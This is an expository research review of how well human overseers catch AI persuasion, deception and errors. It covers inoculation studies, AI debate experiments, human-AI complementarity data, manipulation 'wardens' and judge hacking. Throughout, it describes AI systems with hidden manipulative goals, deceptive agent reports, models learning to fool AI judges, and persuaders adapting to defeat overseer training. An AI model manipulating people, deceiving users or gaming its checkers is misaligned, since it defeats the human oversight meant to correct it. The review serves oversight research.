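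The largest of these experiments took place around the 2024 US presidential election. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o prepare rebuttals of false rumours about voter fraud and voter rolls. Registered voters received the rebuttals before reading published articles that contained the rumours. About nine in ten of the 5,432 participants got their material from a chatbot, and the rest from a written article. A comparison group received material on neutral topics in the same formats.

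The rebuttals lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the difference was 0.20 points about a week or more later. They also lowered belief by nearly half a point in rumours on the topic that participants hadn't covered. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to misinformation, but it could also mean that participants had become more doubtful about anything alarming they read about elections. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no true reports of election problems.

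### Better judgment or more doubt

Signal detection theory gives a way to separate them. Let H be the share of true claims that a person accepts and F the share of false claims. The function z turns each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes -0.25. Two numbers then describe the person's judgment:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

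Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell true claims from false ones. Response bias, c, measures which answer they lean toward. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, a negative c means a leaning toward "true" and a positive c a leaning toward "false".

Suppose training cuts a reviewer's acceptance of false claims from 40% to 20%, but also cuts their acceptance of true claims from 80% to 60%.

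| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | -0.3 |
| After training that adds only caution | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| After training that improves judgment | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the reviewer is no better at telling true claims from false ones than before. A study that tested only false claims couldn't distinguish the second row from the third.

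Caution alone is sometimes worth having. If 2% of 1,000 claims are false, the cautious reviewer rejects 4 more false claims and 196 more true ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a false claim does at least 49 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That might be true when an agent asks to delete a hospital's records, but it is unlikely for routine changes to a website. For those changes, the organisation could also get the same caution without a course by telling reviewers to reject anything they doubt.

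None of the experiments on warnings and lessons can properly separate better judgment from more caution.

| Experiment | Persuader | What it argued for | Can it separate judgment from caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 in conversation | Either side of a political question | No, the questions had no agreed answer |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | GPT-4.1 in conversation | The view most economists hold | No, it never argued for the mistaken view |
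| Fan and colleagues | GPT-4o in conversation | A charity, a swindle or a hotel | Only roughly, by comparing honest and dishonest requests |
| Szabó and colleagues | Fixed essays | False claims | No, it never argued for a true claim |
| Linegar and colleagues | Published articles | False rumours | No, it never argued for a true claim |

In the study by Fan and colleagues, participants who had taken the tutorial were less likely to give in to the swindler, but also to the charity, and the researchers acknowledge that this looks like general resistance. The researchers also see signs of discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the swindler, but this compares only people who had already given in. Participants who had taken the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more truthful, but by the researchers' own count, that agent relied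 on biased information more than the others did, so the higher rating isn't obviously better judgment.

Better evidence comes from research on headlines and social media posts, where experimenters can easily include true items. An early reanalysis of eight studies suggested that inoculation games mostly make people call more news false. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell true items from false ones. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier result and quotes the researchers' conclusion that inoculation doesn't make people more inclined to answer "false".

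The improvement is real but small. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pools 12 comparisons and estimates it at 0.20 standard deviations. At that size, the average inoculated person would do better than about 58% of people without the training, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson in judging accuracy made people better at recognising false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but made no difference to their judgments of true statements or of false ones that supported action.

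Inoculation may also work partly by leading people to avoid bad sources. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues taught some of their 3,007 participants how campaigns use fake experts. These participants became less likely to click on unreliable headlines, but no more likely to click on reliable ones. When participants were made to read a misleading article, the researchers found no evidence that the lesson reduced the damage to participants' beliefs. This second result is closer to a reviewer's situation, because a reviewer has to read the agent's description.

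The studies that measured discernment well used headlines, posts and articles, which can't answer a reader's objections. The studies that used AI models in conversation mostly measured how much people's views changed. Neither group tested whether people can recognise when an AI model is wrong, so an organisation that wants its overseers to do this has to combine evidence from both.

### Noticing a trick

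*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged debates between AIs. The participants sometimes noticed manipulation, but the experiment didn't train them to do so. The researchers generated 68 debates about detective stories. In each, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. Each of 369 online participants read one debate and chose who was guilty, with a small bonus for the right answer.

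In 64 of the debates, one side padded its argument, added technical jargon, committed a logical fallacy or kept returning to facts from its opening. The true side used these rhetorical tricks as often as the false side did. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the experiment was too small to confirm that any one of them worked.

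Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested them on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if its trick moved at least one judge's verdict and moved none the wrong way, and they rewrote the rest. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to tricks selected to work on judges, not to average ones. A persuader trained to win would select tricks in the same way, on a much larger scale.

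Many judges explained their verdicts in writing. In debates containing a trick, 8 of the 13 judges who mentioned a bias (62%) sided with the debater who had used the trick, as did 104 of the 162 (64%) who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning. Only 2 of the 8 judges who based their verdict on an inconsistency sided with that debater, compared with 119 of the 188 others. This is weak evidence that overseers should learn to look for inconsistencies, because the group was so small and all eight had read the easiest of the four stories.

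After the verdict, the researchers also asked everyone which side had seemed more biased. The 88 people who correctly identified the side with the trick had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%). Yet they were right about the culprit about as often (52% compared with 51%). The side arguing for the right answer used tricks half the time, so rejecting the side that used them ruled out as many right answers as wrong ones. This result from real judges matches the worked case. Some people may also have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

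Judges weren't good at noticing tricks. About 55% reported some bias in debates that contained a trick, compared with 49% in debates that didn't. Judges who said they were familiar with the trick in their debate went along with it as often as the others did. A course that teaches overseers the names of common tricks could therefore fail, because knowing about a trick may not be enough to resist it. However, people who say they know a trick may not have practised spotting it.

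The kind of evidence judges relied on seemed to matter more. Those who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on something else. Most of this difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, where the physical clue pointed to the thief. In the easiest story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also didn't stop judges from siding with the debater who used a trick. Training people to check the evidence would therefore have to teach them which evidence is relevant.

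Speaking order affected accuracy more than the tricks affected verdicts. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An organisation could deal with this without training anyone by having both debaters write at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did.

### How quickly the protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested how long inoculation lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people. The experiments used a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, a game called *Bad News* in which players spread made-up misinformation, and a short video about manipulative emotional language. The table gives the trained participants' advantage over untrained ones, in standard deviations.

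| Lesson | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the reminder |

The text and the game lost about half or more of their effect in the first nine days. The video started weaker but kept over three-quarters of its effect for a month, although the researchers judge overall that video effects can lose significance within two weeks without a reminder. The text covered one specific claim, which may have made it easier to remember than the game's six general techniques.

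As a reminder nine days after the video, some people watched it again, some watched a new video about the danger of misinformation, and some watched one that went over how to recognise manipulative language. The last group did best, at 0.44. Those who watched the video about the danger were at 0.26, hardly better than the 0.23 of those who had no reminder. Across the experiments, the best predictor of resistance was how much of the lesson people remembered. For overseers, a monthly email repeating that AI systems can deceive people may therefore do less than one that goes over what to check.

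Testing people can work as a reminder too. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game was gone after two months, but lasted for three when researchers kept testing the players. An organisation that plants known errors to give reviewers feedback could get this benefit without extra testing.

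Training takes longer to become worthwhile if its protection fades. If the text's protection falls in a straight line between the three measurements, it averages about 54% of its starting level over the first 29 days. The half-hour lesson in the earlier break-even case needed 19 days to beat the alternative. It needs about 38 days if the number of errors it prevents falls at the same rate as the text's effect and then levels off. The lesson is still worthwhile if the model stays in use for six months, but not if a new model replaces it every month and each new model needs a new lesson.

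These figures come from people who went back to their ordinary lives. An overseer who uses the lesson every day might forget it more slowly, or might approve hundreds of honest requests in a row and stop expecting a bad one. Nobody has measured how well a warning about AI persuasion still works after weeks of reviewing an AI system's work.

### Training people at work

Phishing is the closest workplace equivalent that researchers have studied on a large scale. Employees receive deceptive messages among many harmless ones and must decide which to act on. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health for eight months. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing emails, and most employees who clicked on one immediately received a lesson.

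The lessons helped very little. Trained employees had a failure rate less than two percentage points below that of untrained ones, and having recently completed the annual security course made no clear difference. The lessons' effect was small partly because people hardly looked at them, and most visits to the training page lasted under a minute. Employees who have just clicked on the wrong link want to get back to work, whereas participants in a persuasion experiment are paid to read a warning and have nothing else on the screen.

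The content of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2% of employees clicked on a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change in the holiday policy. An attacker who learns which message works can therefore gain many times more clicks than the training prevents. Hospital employees are an imperfect comparison for AI overseers, because checking requests is an overseer's job and only a small part of a nurse's. A small group of paid overseers with time set aside for training would probably take it more seriously.

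Research on lie detection is more encouraging. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues combined 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016) and found that training improved overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, people got better at recognising lies (effect size 0.42), while their recognition of truths did not measurably change (0.06). Training therefore modestly improved their discernment rather than just making them more suspicious.

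Training worked better when it taught people to focus on what someone said instead of body language or tone of voice. This is good news for overseers, who usually have only text. But the signs of human lying may not appear in text from an AI system, which doesn't get nervous and can keep a long story consistent. Lie-detection experiments also typically use statements recorded in advance, so the liar can't learn what the judges were taught.

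### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have trained people to resist an AI persuader and then let the persuader adapt to the training. The models in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by Fan and colleagues could respond to each participant's messages, but nobody told them about the warning or tutorial, or improved them using conversations with people who had received it. Hackenburg and colleagues let human debaters study the AI models that had beaten them, giving the people, rather than the AI, a chance to adapt. Davidson's proposal includes a contest in which the persuader could adapt to the training, but it has not been run.

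The measured benefits come from a persuader's first encounter with trained people, before it has had a chance to adapt. A warning that cuts persuasion by 48% might keep most of its effect against a persuader that has adapted to it, or lose all of it within a few rounds.

A good test would compare equal numbers of trained and untrained participants. Half of each group would face a persuader that had practised on untrained people, and the other half would face one that had practised for just as long on trained people. The practice must be equal, because otherwise a persuader that had simply practised more would look as if it had adapted to the training.

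Let S(i, j) be the sensitivity of people with training i when they face a persuader that practised on people with training j, where 0 means no training and 1 means training. The share of the benefit that survives adaptation is

$$R = \frac{S(1,1) - S(0,0)}{S(1,0) - S(0,0)}$$

Suppose untrained people have a sensitivity of 0.8, and training raises it to 1.2 against the persuader that practised on untrained people. If trained people score only 0.9 against the persuader that practised on them, R is 0.25, meaning three-quarters of the benefit is lost. Existing studies of AI persuaders could at best have measured the rise from 0.8 to 1.2. The fourth group, S(0,1), in which untrained people face the persuader that practised on trained people, would help explain a low R. If that persuader does unusually well against untrained people too, it has become better at persuasion in general, whereas if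 it does well only against trained people, it has learned to exploit the training.

Training could make people too trusting of messages that don't show the warning signs they learned. For example, people who have learned that padding is suspicious may trust a short description too much, and those who have learned that AI models present one side may relax when a model starts by admitting a weakness in its own case.

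The easiest way to let a persuader adapt is to show it the training material and ask it to plan around what people were taught. A stronger method would use a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies, as in *The levers of political persuasion*. Researchers would retrain the reward model on conversations with trained people, then repeat this with new participants until the persuader stopped improving.

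The questions would need known answers. As in real oversight, the persuader should usually argue for the true answer, and participants should be able to look at the evidence. The experiment should also retest participants after a month, with reminders for some of them.

Recruiting enough participants is feasible. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy, researchers need roughly 1,500 judgments in each group. At ten judgments per person, the four groups need about 600 people in total, or somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several times as many. If only a small share of the persuader's arguments were for false answers, the experiment would need many more judgments to measure how often people caught them. The practice rounds would also add to the cost, because each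 needs newly trained people whom the persuader hasn't met.

Some kinds of training would probably remain more effective than others once an AI adapts to them. If reviewers learn to distrust jargon and padding, the AI can easily stop using them. A reviewer who always opens the test file is harder to fool, because the AI then has to write tests that look convincing, which takes more work and leaves more evidence for others to find. It could still write tests that pass without checking anything important, and the reviewer would need to know the code to notice.

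How soon the model adapts to overseers' training depends on the overseer's job. With graders, it adapts by default, because RLHF trains the model on their verdicts, which reflect whatever they learned in a course. A reviewer who approves the actions of a finished model has more time, since the model doesn't change when the reviewer rejects something. That protection lasts until the developer trains the next version on the reviewer's approvals.

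## Whether people catch errors that AI checkers miss

People who are worse judges than an AI checker can still be worth having alongside it if they catch some of what it misses. Suppose a checker catches 90 of 100 bad pull requests and a human reviewer catches only 60. If those 60 include 6 of the 10 that the checker missed, the two together catch 96. A second AI checker that catches 88 would add less than the reviewer if it also missed most of those 10.

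In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues define two shares that determine how much people could add. Let H be 1 when the people's verdict on an item is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let A do the same for the AI system's verdict:

$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1)$$

The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong. Someone who always knew which verdict to believe would exceed the AI's accuracy by Ω and the people's accuracy by R.

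Shi and colleagues measured both shares on 3,957 items with 416 online workers. The workers decided, for example, whether an AI assistant had deceived its user or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. At least three workers judged each item without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
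|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%. Perfect selection between them would reach 78.0%.

People and Sonnet shared many mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but they were right on only 36.7%. On seven of the eight sets of questions, people still corrected more of Sonnet's errors than another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, did, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate than the human groups overall.

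The 12.7% is not an estimate of how often people would correct an AI checker in ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, because people can't add much when the AI is nearly always right. They rejected several safety tests for that reason, including one on finding back doors in code, where the model scored 95.8%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are also well behind today's best models.

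What people caught depended on the task. When robot plans spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet would have allowed, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have allowed. People were also sometimes too cautious. They refused 15 safe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that they accepted.

People mostly corrected Sonnet's false alarms on reports from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. They correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet had called deceptive. But they caught no deceptive reports that Sonnet missed, while Sonnet caught four that they missed. A high Ω on a deception test therefore may not mean that people are catching lies.

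### AI help led people to repeat the AI's mistakes

The obvious way to combine people and AI is to give people the AI's advice, and Shi and colleagues tried this in two forms. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and didn't show which it ranked first. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it had high confidence in, and left the rest to the person.

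Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. Two large changes nearly cancel out in these averages.

| Kind of help | People's accuracy when that AI was right | People's accuracy when that AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's list of answers | Rose from 76% to 84% | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | Rose from 78% to 89% | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% |

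Without help, people corrected about 504 of Sonnet's errors. With Sonnet's list, they corrected about 283.

Hiding the AI's first choice didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, people seldom picked the right one (11% of the time on the deception questions). The written reasons may have made the AI's first choice sound best even without a label.

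In one deception question, an assistant told a user they were "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. When the user asked what it knew about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three people who judged this reply without help called it deceptive. Sonnet rated "truthful" as the best answer, and two of the three people who saw Sonnet's list agreed, even though the list also included the correct reading.

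The effect on unsafe robot plans is the most worrying for oversight. People judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions, and 81.2% with Sonnet's list. With the list, the share of dangerous plans that people missed rose from about one in ten to almost one in five. However, people with help also accepted more of the safe plans.

The researchers can't confirm that they assigned people to the different kinds of help at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of these results. But a group of weaker judges would probably have done worse on every kind of question. These groups did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as they would if they were deferring to it. Deference can also improve accuracy. On questions about when law or medicine should treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help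 raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

### Choosing which verdict to believe

An organisation could avoid this problem by collecting the two verdicts separately and letting a rule choose between them. Suppose the rule picks the people's verdict on a fraction g of the items that only people got right, and on a fraction b of the items that only the AI got right. If the AI's own accuracy is a, the accuracy of the combination is

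$$a + g\,\Omega - b\,R$$

Using Sonnet's shares, a rule with g = 1/2 and b = 1/5 would gain 6.4 points and lose 3.1, a net gain of 3.3. Always choosing people would lose 2.8 points overall.

Shi and colleagues tested such rules in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they counted only the rule that did best on the test items, which favours the rules. Even so, these rules did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two judges alone.

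Most of the rules relied on the AI's confidence, such as how often it gave the same answer in five attempts. On 39 unsafe robot plans that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on this measure kept Sonnet's answer. Another rule, fitted to Gemini's answers, never used people's answers, so it missed all 418 of their corrections.

The researchers also had an AI model read each question and decide who should answer it, but this did no better on average than using the AI alone. On the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, which are the closest to safety oversight, about 59% of people's corrections were missed by both this method and the rule based on repeated answers. On the other tasks, only 3% or 4% were missed by both.

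Some decisions don't need a rule for choosing which judge to trust. An organisation can simply block a robot plan whenever either judge objects. On the fully specified plans, adding people's objections to Sonnet's would have stopped 48 more unsafe plans than Sonnet alone, but also 15 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe plan could start a fire and a refused safe plan only means asking again. It doesn't work for grading answers, because a wrong rejection also teaches the model something false.

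### Debates, votes and discussion

A judge in a debate also gets AI help, but can't just copy it because the two debaters disagree. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debating subjects such as supersonic airliners and 3D-printed organs. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

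The debate group's starting accuracy seems to have been low by chance. People across the whole experiment started at 48.5%, and measured from there, the gain would be about nine points rather than sixteen. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is also a poor safeguard alone, although confidence helps identify the better verdicts. Among people who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right.

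Weaker AI models gained less than people did from the same debates. When Carro and colleagues let the models start from their own beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and three other commercial models showed no clear change. All five still scored far higher than the people, probably because they already had many of the facts. People may have gained more because they had more to learn, so the experiment doesn't establish that people are better than the models at weighing arguments.

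The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the subject before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom gave it up, and its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But a model may defend the belief just to follow the instruction, so this is an imperfect test of whether AI judges can change their minds.

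Accuracy was highest when Carro and colleagues regrouped the verdicts of individual human judges and counted them as votes. After the debate, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3%. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time, so voting added between one and four points, and most of the improvement came from the debate.

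Discussing the question did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other people discussed the question with two AI models and went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but either change could be due to chance.

Results from panels of AI judges suggest that discussion can do harm by leading outnumbered judges to give up correct answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer in 26% of cases and a wrong one in 18%. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

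Panels with a mixture of models did better. In seven-member panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The researchers gave these judges different personas as well as different models, so they can't tell which kind of variety helped. For human overseers, it is safer to record everyone's verdict before any discussion, so that the group can still count the original votes if the discussion goes badly.

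Judges with strong beliefs are a harder test, because they may reject good evidence for the other side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether cloth masks filter as well as surgical ones. GPT-4o had access to relevant sources when it argued, and the judges could ask it questions.

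| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Debate was clearly better than consultancy only for people with mainstream views, because sceptics also improved somewhat with a consultant.

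In 140 sessions, a lone consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and only 49% of those judges kept the right answer. Debate led to fewer of these changes. Among people with mainstream views, judges moved from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Hearing an opponent object to the false argument seems to help people keep a right answer.

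With debate, AI judges without a persona were 69.8% accurate, about the same as people. AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs did better, at 78.5%. Rahman and colleagues also report how often people and AI judges agreed, which makes it possible to estimate Ω. The ordinary AI judge agreed with people on 67.9% of judgments. Each claim was either true or false, so whenever the two disagreed, exactly one was right. Because they were about equally accurate, people were right in about half of these disagreements, or about 16% of all judgments. For the AI judges with personas, the figure is about 13%, which still leaves a sizeable share for people to correct.

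### Knowledge that models lacked

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people's earlier successes depended on knowing things that the models of the time didn't. In a 2022 experiment by Sam Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people were most accurate when they sent the model no messages, and each further exchange was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer.

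The researchers infer that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. That is enough to beat both people alone and the model alone, but it doesn't require anyone to find a flaw in what the model wrote.

Harder questions probably led to longer chats, which could also explain the pattern. And the explanation that people used earlier knowledge fits only one of the experiment's two tasks. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a long story they had never read. People and the model together still did better than either did alone, and the length of the chat made no clear difference.

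If people's advantage comes mainly from knowledge, that advantage will shrink as models learn more. The table assumes a milder version of the problem, in which people's overall accuracy stays at 62.5% and they keep correcting 36.7% of the AI's errors, as they did with Sonnet.

| AI's accuracy | Only people right | Only the AI right | Right answers lost for each error corrected, if people always decide |
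|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 7.3% | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| 95% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 19 |

People would still remove 36.7% of the AI's errors if someone knew when to trust their judgment over the AI's. But those cases get much harder to find as the AI improves. By Recchia and colleagues' account, the percentage would also fall, because more of the remaining errors would involve things people don't know.

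However, some errors don't come from ignorance. Sonnet may well have known that a plan was dangerous but failed to apply that knowledge, and a deceptive AI gives wrong answers deliberately. Teaching models more facts wouldn't remove either kind of error, so people may keep an advantage in catching them for longer. But this shouldn't be assumed, since people caught no lies in the trading reports that Sonnet missed.

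In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of earlier knowledge. They asked questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident even in wrong answers, and their written explanations help to show why. Many treated the fact that they had found nothing contradicting the AI as support for its answer. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and concluded that it must be right.

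The second group of freelancers could earn $15 extra for each correct answer, but they still grew more confident in the AI's errors. Experts reviewed the AI's suggestions for what to research on the questions it had got wrong, and thought that only 39% would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web, without seeing the AI's answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. But even with the same average score, people who work alone give an organisation a second opinion to compare with the AI's, while people who have seen the AI's answer may mostly repeat it.

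Showing people both sides seemed to help when the AI was wrong. In the earlier experiment with 192 people, those who read an AI-written argument for each answer were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, though they were no more accurate than the AI overall. Some participants also found errors by questioning the AI until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues doubt this would work against a capable deceiver that stays consistent.

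### Training people to be independent

All these judges were online workers, and none of the experiments was designed to train them as overseers. Shi and colleagues advertised pay of $15 for a session of about an hour. Trained overseers might have corrected many more of Sonnet's errors, or fewer if the training taught them to reason as the AI does or to trust it more.

Overall accuracy is a poor target for training people who will work beside an AI checker, because it may reward copying the checker. Someone who copied Sonnet on every item would have scored 65.3%, more than the 62.5% people scored on their own, but would have corrected none of its errors. It would be better to score people on the items the checker gets wrong. The trainer would also need to count how many of the checker's right answers they reject, because on yes-or-no questions a person who always disagreed with the checker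 would correct all its errors.

Practice cases should therefore include many of the checker's past mistakes, especially confident ones, mixed with cases it got right. The reviewer with the pull request might practise on descriptions that the checker wrongly approved five times out of five. Each new checker would need new practice cases.

People can also learn to ask what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong, and then look for it. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study often stopped once they had found nothing against the AI's answer. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the answer is right if the search was unlikely to turn up a contradiction.

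Overseers also need to know when they are likely to be right, because the selection rules failed partly for lack of a good signal of which verdicts were right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the human raters scored 0.64 at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence. Practice with feedback could teach people to state their confidence more accurately, which would make votes weighted by confidence more reliable.

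Giving every overseer the same course could make their mistakes more alike. An organisation might do better to teach some reviewers to trace what the code does and others to test it with unusual inputs, then collect their verdicts separately. Nobody has tested whether varied training makes human panels more accurate, and the fact that variety helped the AI panels only hints that it might.

Testing whether a course has worked requires many examples of the checker's errors. If the checker is right 95% of the time, 1,000 ordinary items contain only 50 errors. A course that raised the share of those errors people catch from 37% to 47% would produce five more corrections, too few to distinguish from luck. An organisation would have to collect several hundred known errors, by drawing on past failures or planting new ones, and test people on them before and after the course.

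## Whether AI checking, interpretability and control can replace trained people

An organisation that collects known errors to test its reviewers can also use them to test an AI checker, which can work through all of them in minutes. If the checker does well, the organisation might ask why it should train reviewers at all. AI checkers, interpretability and AI control can each take over some of an overseer's work, but so far all three leave some decisions to people.

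### A second AI that warns the person

Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether an AI checker, or "warden", can protect people from a manipulative AI. Each of 120 online participants made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking with an AI system. In two of the four, chosen at random, the system had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden, and 30.4% when a warden read the conversation and sent the participant private warnings.

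The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it was watching, with no special training for the job. The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the person too. In these, wardens cut the rate of successful manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even wardens much less capable than the manipulator lowered it by about 21 percentage points, so manipulation may be easier to detect than to carry out.

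The warden lowered the manipulator's success by 45 points in the investment decision but only 19 in hiring, a difference that could be due to chance. In hiring, it also raised false alarms by flagging ordinary talk about the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

False alarms like these made people less willing to take good advice. When the AI system was honest, participants with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often. Suppose that giving in to a manipulator does as much harm as turning down good advice, and that a share m of conversations are manipulative. Adding a warden then improves the share of good outcomes by

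$$35.0\,m - 8.6\,(1-m)$$

percentage points, which is positive only if more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If only 2% are, a successful manipulation has to do about 12 times as much harm as a rejected piece of good advice before the warden is worth having. That could easily be true when an agent asks for access to someone's files. False alarms were also cheap in that scenario, since participants usually offered something narrower, such as uploading a single file, and seldom refused outright.

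The participant still had to decide whether to believe the warden, and nearly a third of the manipulation attempts worked anyway. No group received a lesson or a written warning instead of a warden, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warden protects people better than either. The manipulator also had no chance to practise against the protection, a weakness shared by the studies of training.

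### Training a model against an AI judge

Developers have a practical reason to train a model on an AI checker's verdicts, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), more than anyone can read quickly. But this training makes checking harder, because the model may learn to fool the AI checker, just as RLHF can teach it to fool a human grader.

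Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with small models trained on school mathematics. Each model earned reward when a fixed AI judge marked its answer correct. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of answers to new problems that the judge approved rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The strongest judge approved another model's solution that was right until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

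Across 12 pairings of model and judge, no model's accuracy improved by more than four points. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the AI judges' mistakes had probably held it back. The smaller model did not clearly improve either way.

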